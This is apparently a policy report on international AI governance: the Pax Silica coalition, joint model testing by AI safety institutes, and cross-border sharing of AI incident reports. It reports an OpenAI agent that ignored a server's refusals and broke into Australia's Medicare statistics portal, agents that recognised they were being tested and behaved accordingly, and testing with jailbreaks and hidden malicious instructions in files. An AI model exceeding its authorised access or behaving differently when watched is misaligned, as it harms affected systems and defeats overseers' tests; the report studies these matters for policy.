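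The next day in Beijing, Wong and Premier Li Qiang discussed international coordination on AI safety. They also welcomed a technical comparison of the two countries' AI rules by a Singaporean agency and a Chinese research academy, made so that companies working in both countries would not have to show twice that they meet the same requirement. Singapore had already compared its rules with the main American framework for managing AI risks. Singapore didn't announce a new formal dialogue with China on AI.

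In The Straits Times' *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*, Wong accepts that technology may have to split in sensitive, advanced areas, but he wants countries to use whatever they like elsewhere. He gives self-driving vehicles as an example. Two Chinese companies already run commercial trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028.

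This position is compatible with American chip controls, which Singapore may have little choice about accepting. The November US restrictions on advanced chip shipments cover Singapore even though it was an original signatory.

Australia went further than Singapore. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also met Xi on 20 November, then travelled to Beijing, where he and Li agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the safety, governance and uses of AI. Berliner Zeitung's *China und Australien* notes that the agreement includes no joint development of AI. According to Albanese, about a quarter of Australia's exports go to China.

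Some of that trade is under pressure again. China now applies an extra 55% duty to Australian beef once imports pass a yearly quota, which they did in June. Australia's iron ore, which China spared in 2020 because its steel mills needed it, is also less safe now. A state company negotiates purchases for China's steel industry, and The Straits Times' *Xi hails 'comprehensive turnaround' in China-Australia ties* describes its talks with Australian miners as increasingly fraught. Chinese mills still need the ore, but a single large buyer can push harder on price or refuse one company's product while buying from another. If Beijing punished Australia again, r could be higher than last time.

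Neither government broke a promise, since Pax Silica's texts don't forbid members to discuss AI with China. Washington was itself arranging a channel with Beijing for warnings about AI incidents. Talking about safety also does little to weaken chip controls, and it could even help if officials learn how Chinese developers test their models. The risk for the coalition is more gradual, because a government that wants to keep a useful dialogue with Beijing has one more reason to resist when Washington asks for a new restriction.

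The UAE makes a similar calculation, though it is closer to Washington. Its assistant foreign minister, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that the goal was "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners" (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026).

### Does vagueness help the group survive?

Vague wording has helped Pax Silica to grow from 7 members to 26 in under a year. Wong and Albanese signed a few days before they met Xi, which would have been much harder if the text had named China. China's foreign ministry only complained about "exclusive groupings", and Beijing doesn't appear to have punished anyone for signing. A loose group can also let willing members move ahead of the others. Ten members have agreed on a definition of what they should protect, which could be the first step towards a common list of controlled goods.

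Pax Silica has survived so far without asking members to give anything up. In 2026 Kazakhstan joined a Chinese organisation, Singapore began upgrading its trade agreement with China, and Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing. All three remain members because none of these decisions conflicted with what they had signed. The serious chip controls in the coalition, such as Japan's, are older than Pax Silica and rest on national law, so they would stay in place if the group dissolved. In the decision rule, m and p·r are both close to zero for a member that only signs, so its decision to stay is almost no evidence of how much it values the coalition.

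Earlier cases suggest that vagueness weakens a group more than the lack of a treaty does. CoCom had no treaty but lasted, and its members had lists of controlled goods, weekly meetings and a veto. The Chip 4 group, which was both informal and vague, soon dropped out of public discussion. Vague wording makes a group easy to join, but someone still has to keep it active. The Trump administration does this for Pax Silica, which has not yet been through a change of US president.

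The evidence so far suggests that the December and June texts contain no commitments a member could break. The San Francisco group could still become more binding. Signs would include a shared list of sensitive goods, an agreement to tell one another about refused export licences, or a new national law that a member passed to carry out a working group's decision. Another sign would be Singapore checking, under its own law, which Chinese companies rent advanced chips in its data centres, because it would be accepting real damage to its relations with China.

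## Joint testing by the network of AI safety institutes

Six of Pax Silica's seven founders also belong to the network of AI safety institutes, which has run joint tests of AI models. The network links government institutes that study what advanced models can do and whether their safeguards work. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

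### From Seoul to San Francisco

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to make their institutes' work compatible. The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Kenya joined the network although it had not signed the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy, which had signed it, did not join separately from the EU.

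The members accepted no legal duties. They divided the work into three tracks. South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, lists these as risks from synthetic content such as deepfakes, testing of AI systems, and risk assessment of the most advanced systems. Donald Trump had won the US presidential election two weeks before the meeting, so everyone there knew that the policy of the chair, the United States, might soon change.

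### One model, three scores

Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot to see whether they would get the same results from testing the same model. They chose Llama-3.1 405B, which anyone can download, and public tests on which the best models already scored well. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot.

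All three institutes tested the model on a set of school maths problems, showing it eight worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. The American institute measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The American and British margins of error were about half a point, so chance could not explain the spread. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and traced the differences to how they had extracted the model's final answers and the limits they had set on how long it could reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

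The gap on a reading test was larger, and it came from different testing methods, not a mistake. The test included some questions that the text didn't answer, to see whether the model would invent an answer. The British institute gave the model basic instructions, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. The American institute spent time improving the instructions and let the model reason first, and it scored 82.7. The American method is probably better for finding out what a determined criminal could get out of a model, while the British method is closer to casual use.

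A government can't interpret a partner's test score without knowing the settings used, because two equally capable models may score nine points apart under different settings.

### Ten languages and an automated judge

For the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise testing how well models' safeguards work in different languages, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The full report is *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), by Vij, Chua and colleagues. The institutes started with about 700 English prompts on violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are tricks for making a model ignore its safety rules. They translated these into nine languages, including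 Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, which produced over 6,000 translated prompts.

Singapore ran the prompts through two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A different model then classified each answer as acceptable or not, and speakers of each language checked the classifications. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems.

The human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points.

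The automated judge disagreed with the Japanese reviewers on 18.9% of answers and with the Telugu reviewers on 15%. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one prompt, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked if it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what kind of sample a laboratory would need and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged an invasion of privacy. An institute that relied on the judge to save money would overestimate how safe the models were.

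The exercise also showed that prompts need to be adapted to each country as well as translated. Canadian reviewers pointed out that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* didn't test respect for copyright in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016.

### Agents with simulated tools

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using tools such as email or a web browser. The network published its tests of agents in July 2025, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its staff gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that the agents could not cause real harm. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file containing a hidden malicious instruction.

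The agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. These rates are much lower than in the language exercise, but the models and tasks were different. They reflect both safety and competence. On some harmless tasks, an agent failed because it couldn't use the tools, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in failures of execution.

Small differences between languages in these results mean little, because with 156 tasks and a pass rate near 40%, the margin of error from chance alone is about eight percentage points either way. The institutes also ran each combination of model and language only once. They used two automated judges this time, which disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

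A few agents also noticed they were being tested. One agreed to invent an identity and apply for a social security number, and described the task as an exercise. It might have refused if the application had looked real, so the test could not show what it would do in real use.

The United Kingdom led a separate set of tests on hacking. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that its AI Office, which represents the EU in the network, ran them with British and Australian teams. The teams gave two models hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text a model could process barely helped.

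Repeated attempts mattered more than longer ones. One model tried each of 79 puzzles ten times, and on 45 of them it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Five attempts gave almost as reliable an estimate as ten, so an institute with little money can run each puzzle five times without paying for longer attempts.

### Who ran the models

The institutes did not share the work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists each member's documented role in the three exercises. Singapore and the United Kingdom helped lead all three and ran models in each. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise.

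Canada is rich, so money cannot be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues point out that the documents don't show whether either country wanted a bigger role. But a member that only translates prompts and reviews answers cannot check a partner's results by repeating the test. The arrangement also makes the network depend heavily on two institutes. The network would have more trouble replacing Singapore than it had replacing the United States.

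The American role shrank quickly. The US institute helped lead the pilot, but it is recorded only as giving some advice on the hacking tests in February 2025, and it took no part in the agent exercise. The British, European and Australian teams still used its version of one set of hacking puzzles.

### Dropping the word "safety"

Britain was the first to rename its institute. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious threats, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks, commit crimes or help make chemical or biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute was already studying most of these threats, so the change was mainly one of emphasis.

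The American change went further. At the Paris summit that same week, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept its voluntary agreements with AI companies and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. But it was also told to evaluate foreign adversaries' AI systems and to guard American companies against foreign regulation that Washington considered burdensome, including some written by the EU, another member of the network.

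These changes left the network without a clear leader for a while. Korea AISI notes that members had not agreed on a chair between the Paris summit and July 2025. They still met in Vancouver that month, and the Australian Department of Industry lists the United States among the attendees.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex headlined its 2025 report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. The two members that founded the first safety institutes had already dropped the word from their institutes'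 names, and the network's new name probably made it easier for American officials to stay in the network.

The US institute has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

### What the 2026 guidance settles

Under British coordination, the network has concentrated on advice about how to test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, reports that members agree evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, report how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures.

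The members finished their first best practice document in July. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document tells independent evaluators how to choose a benchmark, keep settings and scoring rules comparable, get the best performance from a model, and record and debug a test. Much of this advice addresses problems that appeared in the pilot. The document builds on guidance from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, so American work continues to shape the network's methods.

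Other questions remain open. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible, except for details that would help attackers or let test questions leak into models' training data. Singapore's institute has written about how to test a complete product, including its tools and filters, and not only the model. France's institute has advised those with few resources to start with cheap tests and to ask first which decision the results could change. Members next plan to work on best practice for testing agents.

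In February they had also left open whether an evaluator needs a "risk model", an account of how what is being measured could lead to harm. Someone testing reading comprehension can do without one, but an institute that measures a model's knowledge of chemistry has to explain how that knowledge might help someone make a weapon, or a minister will not know what to do with the score. Agreement on how to measure is useful, but each government still decides for itself when a result is bad enough to act on.

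### Less joint testing, more advice

The network kept all ten members through the change of US government and the renaming of two institutes. Its members met in Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul, and planned a meeting at India's AI summit. But the joint tests appear to have stopped. The network published three exercises in its first eight months, and Adan and colleagues found no others by October 2026. The institutes may have done joint work that they haven't published.

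It was reasonable to turn to written guidance before running a fourth exercise, because the first three had produced similar lessons about settings, translation and automated judges. Still, more than a year without a published test is a long time when models change every few months. The exercises also left questions that only more testing could answer, such as how often an agent behaves differently because it knows it is in a simulation.

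UK AISI's account of the network's work in 2026 is almost entirely about evaluation methods. It doesn't mention the network's early track on synthetic content, for which Australia and Canada had led a research agenda as recently as July 2025. The work has therefore become both narrower and less substantial. The United States had already withdrawn from the testing before the renaming, so the renaming confirmed this change more than it caused it.

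The American institute is still testing models. In October 2026, it and the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help with either legitimate research or making weapons. FedScoop reports that Scale has tested about 30 models on it, and that they often answered even when they identified a question as risky. Scale says it keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them.

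That secrecy complicates any joint exercise. The most informative tests of dangerous abilities are those few people have seen, and each additional institute that receives the questions makes a leak more likely. The network mostly used public benchmarks, which are easy to share but reveal less to governments about the newest models. Even if its government fully supports cooperation, an institute may prefer to do its most sensitive work alone or with one trusted partner. In late 2024, for example, the American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

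### The Trade and Technology Council

The United States and the EU had an earlier arrangement for cooperating on AI evaluation, the Trade and Technology Council, which did not survive the same change of government. They set it up in 2021 to settle trade irritants and coordinate technology policy, including export controls. Three US cabinet members and two vice-presidents of the European Commission chaired it.

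In December 2022 the council published a joint roadmap on tools for evaluating trustworthy AI. The two sides planned to agree on terms, cooperate on technical standards and measurement tools, and track emerging risks. Their experts published shared definitions of 65 AI terms the following May and updated the list in April 2024.

That month the ministers held their sixth meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, and they have not met since. The council had paused before Trump's return because both sides were heading into elections, and his administration never revived it. The two sides negotiated over tariffs in 2025 without it.

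Neither arrangement was legally binding, so legal force cannot explain why only one lasted. The council needed ministers to meet, and ministers wanted announcements. It also had to deal with bitter trade disputes, such as those over steel and American subsidies for electric cars, which could harm its technical work. The institutes' staff can cooperate without ministerial meetings, announcements or trade disputes. They met alongside major AI conferences in Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul, which many of them would have attended anyway, so a minister had little to gain by cancelling the trip.

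The number of members probably mattered at least as much. A two-member council cannot continue if one side loses interest, but the network still had nine other members who could carry on after it lost its first leader. The agent exercise went ahead without the United States, and Britain later took over the coordination.

These differences occurred together, so two cases can't show which mattered most. The Camp David group offers similar evidence, since its military exercises and diplomats' meetings continued after its leaders' summits lapsed. The network also still serves some of the council's purpose. The US institute and the EU's AI Office agreed at Leuven to begin a technical dialogue, and they still meet as members of the network.

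### Why access matters more than Chinese pressure

The network has done almost nothing for China to punish. Joint testing costs a member no sales, so m is zero and p·r is close to zero, and even a modest interest in better tests is enough to keep a government in the network. The network's survival is therefore weak evidence that its members would keep an economically costly promise. Singapore can lead joint exercises and also discuss AI safety with Beijing, because neither activity interferes with the other.

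Beijing might take more interest if the network published a harsh joint assessment of a Chinese model. The American institute criticised the security of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, but it acted alone. Australia, which now has its own AI dialogue with Beijing, might be reluctant to sign such an assessment.

Money also limits the institutes. The British institute has about £66 million a year, while Canada's started with C$50 million over five years. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing power of its own.

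Early access to the most advanced models is the hardest thing to obtain, and American companies make most of those models. The network's exercises mainly avoided this problem by using models that anyone could download. But a government that wants to know about a danger before the public is exposed to it has to test models before release, which requires the developer's agreement.

In 2026 Washington showed that it could prevent this testing too. It asked developers including OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute their new models before release, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, which cites the Telegraph. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* adds that Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1. Washington had withdrawn the request by 11 October,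 after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. A separate American order cut foreign users off from Anthropic's models.

Britain lost access to a model because of a US government request with no obvious basis in law, even though Britain was the network's coordinator and one of Washington's closest allies. The companies could have refused, but they depend on the US government for contracts and goodwill. British law does not require developers to submit models for testing, so Britain could only ask for the decision to be changed.

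The EU has stronger legal powers. Its AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. But they cover only models that a company puts on the European market, so a developer under pressure from Washington could keep a model away from European testers by not selling it there.

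## Sharing information on AI incidents

An AI company usually learns about an incident before any government does. For a warning to reach another country, someone at the company has to recognise the event as an incident and tell officials, and those officials have to pass the warning to people abroad who can act on it.

### What sharing needs and why states hold back

Governments need a common definition of an incident. If one reports only deaths and another reports every time an AI agent opens a file without permission, the second will soon feel that it shares more than it receives. Governments also need laws that require companies to report incidents to them, because officials can share only the incidents they know about.

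The channel for incident reports has to be secure, because a report can expose a flaw that nobody has repaired yet. The sender will also want rules on who may use the report, because a foreign prosecutor might charge the company involved with a crime, and an intelligence agency might prefer to exploit the flaw.

Companies have good reason to fear liability. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July and at least 80 other cyber incidents (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). The complaint says OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents to investigators but made only 27 public (SGGP, *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News). These are allegations, but if they are roughly right, OpenAI disclosed only about a third of the incidents it knew about.

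Governments have their own reasons not to report incidents. A report may reveal what their intelligence agencies can see, and a government whose website an AI agent has broken into would have to admit that its defences failed. Sharing reports would also benefit some governments more than others. Since most leading models are American, the United States would send its partners many reports and receive few in return.

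### Existing rules on reporting

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has done the most work on definitions. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting basic rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. If the event could plausibly have led to such harm but didn't, the OECD calls it a hazard. In 2025 it added a common reporting format with 29 items, seven of them mandatory, but no government or company has to use the format. The OECD also runs a public incident monitor, which relies on news stories and so can't warn anyone of an incident before journalists report it.

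The G7's Hiroshima process, which began in 2023, produced a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Since 2025, companies have been able to publish answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the code, including how they handle incidents. The answers are useful for comparing companies' general practices, but the questionnaire doesn't transmit reports of particular incidents.

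The EU's AI Act does legally require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets more exact deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but the EU has postponed most of the rules for these systems until December 2027 or later.

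Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, usually within 15 days. The state defines these incidents narrowly, mainly as those involving deaths, injuries or catastrophic risks.

Close intelligence partners can share much more sensitive material. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, have exchanged intercepted communications for decades, and their cybersecurity agencies regularly issue joint warnings. The five countries have published no agreement requiring them to report AI incidents to one another.

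### The breach of the Medicare portal

Australia belongs to the OECD, the Five Eyes and the network of AI safety institutes. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) describes a 2026 breach in Australia as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then tried the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It got the server to run instructions sent through a public reporting page, took public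 and non-public data, and wrote a small test file to the server. The portal holds only aggregate statistics, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

By 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, OpenAI's security team had recorded an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government medical statistics portal. On 1 September the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but did not report the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). It's unclear whether Altman knew about it by then.

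At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed the public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff found the message nearly 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach from New York on 24 September, Australian time.

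Nobody noticed the break-in for about 54 days, OpenAI took another 29 to report it, and the Australian government took nine to tell the prime minister's office. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but the company could have sent a short warning at once and the details later. The EU code's five-day limit would have required a report by about 17 August, and even a 15-day limit would have expired before Altman met Marles.

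A quick warning would need later corrections. OpenAI said in its email that there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but a second-hand account in Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự* lists authentication data among what the agent retrieved.

None of the existing arrangements appears to have carried the warning:

| Arrangement | Binding or voluntary | Why it didn't warn Australia |
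|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions and reporting format | Voluntary | No one has to report, and the breach probably counts only as a hazard |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Voluntary | Companies describe their practices, not single incidents |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Reports go to European authorities, and the act may not cover an internal model that is not on the EU market |
| California's reporting law | Binding | The breach caused no injury, and reports go to state officials |
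| Five Eyes | No published duty to report AI incidents | A partner agency would first have had to know about the breach |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Voluntary | Members work on testing methods and have no known incident channel |

The Five Eyes would have been the most natural route for sharing information about the breach, since American and Australian cyber agencies already trust each other with secrets. But it's unclear whether any American official knew about the breach in August, and no federal law clearly required OpenAI to tell the government. The EU's AI Office could pass confidential information to a foreign regulator, but only under an agreement to keep it confidential.

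A definition based on harm also fits this case badly. The agent ignored repeated refusals from the server and broke into a government system, which matters even if it found nothing valuable there. Another agent might use the same method to enter a hospital's system. Governments that want early warnings would need to report unauthorised actions as well as injuries and disruption.

Australia's government set up a task force, which will also consider whether anyone committed a crime. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and according to Báo Mới it is considering a dedicated AI safety body and criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent certain offences. Such a law could require developers to notify an Australian victim directly, without waiting for the US government. But Jose and Thomas note that the US government and American social media companies have already criticised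 Australia's ban on social media for children under 16. Pressure on Australia over incident reporting may therefore come mainly from the United States, its ally, and China's importance as a customer hardly matters.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States has agreed in principle to warn China about AI incidents, although it has no comparable public agreement with Australia.

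An earlier attempt failed in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). A large American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss AI dangers, but the Chinese side dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as "a trap". The two presidents still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency channel revived in spring 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

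On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Their statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence".

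Neither statement makes reporting a legal duty. The Greek technology site InfoCom points out that the White House gave no starting date and didn't say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer on each side.

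Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff. He suggests one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

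Triolo's threshold would require Washington to warn Beijing if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese health statistics portal, while Chan's higher threshold probably wouldn't. Triolo's would produce many more reports, each giving the rival information about American models and Chinese weaknesses. Chan's would protect secrets better but give little warning before serious harm.

The main purpose of sharing information on AI incidents may be to prevent a mistaken response. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would want to know whether the US government had sent it. A prompt call from Washington admitting an accident could help, but only if they believed it. They would be more likely to believe it if Washington had already reported smaller incidents honestly.

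### What has followed, and what partners can expect

Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries were establishing the channel. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Taiwan's United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue, but it's unclear whether it took place.

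Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included the agreement. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no military limits (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

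By December the status of the incident channel was still unclear. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, adds that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting about the channel in Shenzhen. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, urged the two sides to align their definitions and decide which incidents they must report, neither of which they had apparently done.

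America's partners would benefit from a working channel between Washington and Beijing, because a cyber crisis between the two would harm them too. The channel would also make it harder for Washington to criticise partners' own contacts with Beijing, such as Australia's planned AI talks. But neither government's announcement mentions third countries. If an American AI agent harmed both Australia and China, only China would have a promised line to Washington about it.

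Partners might also worry that Washington will trade away chip controls to keep its dialogue with Beijing going. There is little sign of this so far. The Commerce Department's November restrictions on advanced chips came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Still, a partner that keeps an expensive export control partly because it trusts Washington would reasonably want to know what the two governments are discussing. The EU could ask in its own dialogue with the United States on China, which recently resumed after a break of more than two years. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk's summary of the resumed meeting mentions economic security but not AI incidents.

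### The nuclear accident convention

Governments have already built a warning system for nuclear accidents that includes rivals. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which entered into force that October. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all joined, and the convention now has more than 120 parties.

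The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety. A state must then notify the states that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must also supply further details, such as the assumed cause, the weather and its measurements of the release, and update them as events develop.

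Each party must name a contact point, and the IAEA's must be available around the clock. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender provided it in confidence. States do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons but may do so voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers said they would. This exemption probably made it easier for them to join, and an AI agreement might need a similar one for military systems.

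The convention is binding but has no penalties, and it has had few serious tests. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan reported to the IAEA from the first day, but many foreign governments found the information slow and incomplete. The agency's head flew to Tokyo within a week to ask for more information.

A harder case came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. A large group of scientists later concluded that it had most likely come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia. Russia denied this and never reported an accident. It might also have argued that it had no duty to report one, because the levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to harm anyone. Under the convention, the state where an accident happens is the first to judge whether it is serious enough to report, although that state has the most reason to hide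 it.

A similar rule for AI would have required the United States to notify Australia as soon as American officials learned that OpenAI's agent had entered the Medicare portal. The rule would have achieved nothing if OpenAI had not told those officials. Nuclear plants are few, licensed and closely inspected, so a government normally hears quickly about a serious accident. AI companies can run billions of agent tasks without an official watching any of them, and OpenAI took almost two months to find this breach in its own records.

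AI incidents are also easier to conceal than nuclear accidents. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's radiation from over a thousand kilometres away, but the evidence of the Medicare breach was on OpenAI's computers and on an Australian server whose operators had noticed nothing.

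## Coalitions without the United States

About a week before an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, Australians and everyone else in the world lost access to two of the most capable American AI models. The cause was a US export control order against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Many politicians in allied countries took the order as a reason to build AI that Washington could not switch off, and some wanted to build it together.

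### Eighteen days in June

The Commerce Department sent the order on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, including those in the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 was open to the public and has safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 went to fewer customers and lacks some of these safeguards (National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

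An American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and use it to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department gave two legal grounds for its order. A 2018 law lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets it require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, or online access to one as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote access was not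 an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let it control such access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in a letter of 30 June, 18 days after the order (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day.

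### How the allies reacted

The order also cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. By 25 June the EU was negotiating with the White House for access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Britain lobbied for an exemption too. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be at fault if it failed to diversify (Tom's Hardware, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). In France and the Netherlands, politicians from the centre to the far right called for AI under national or European control.

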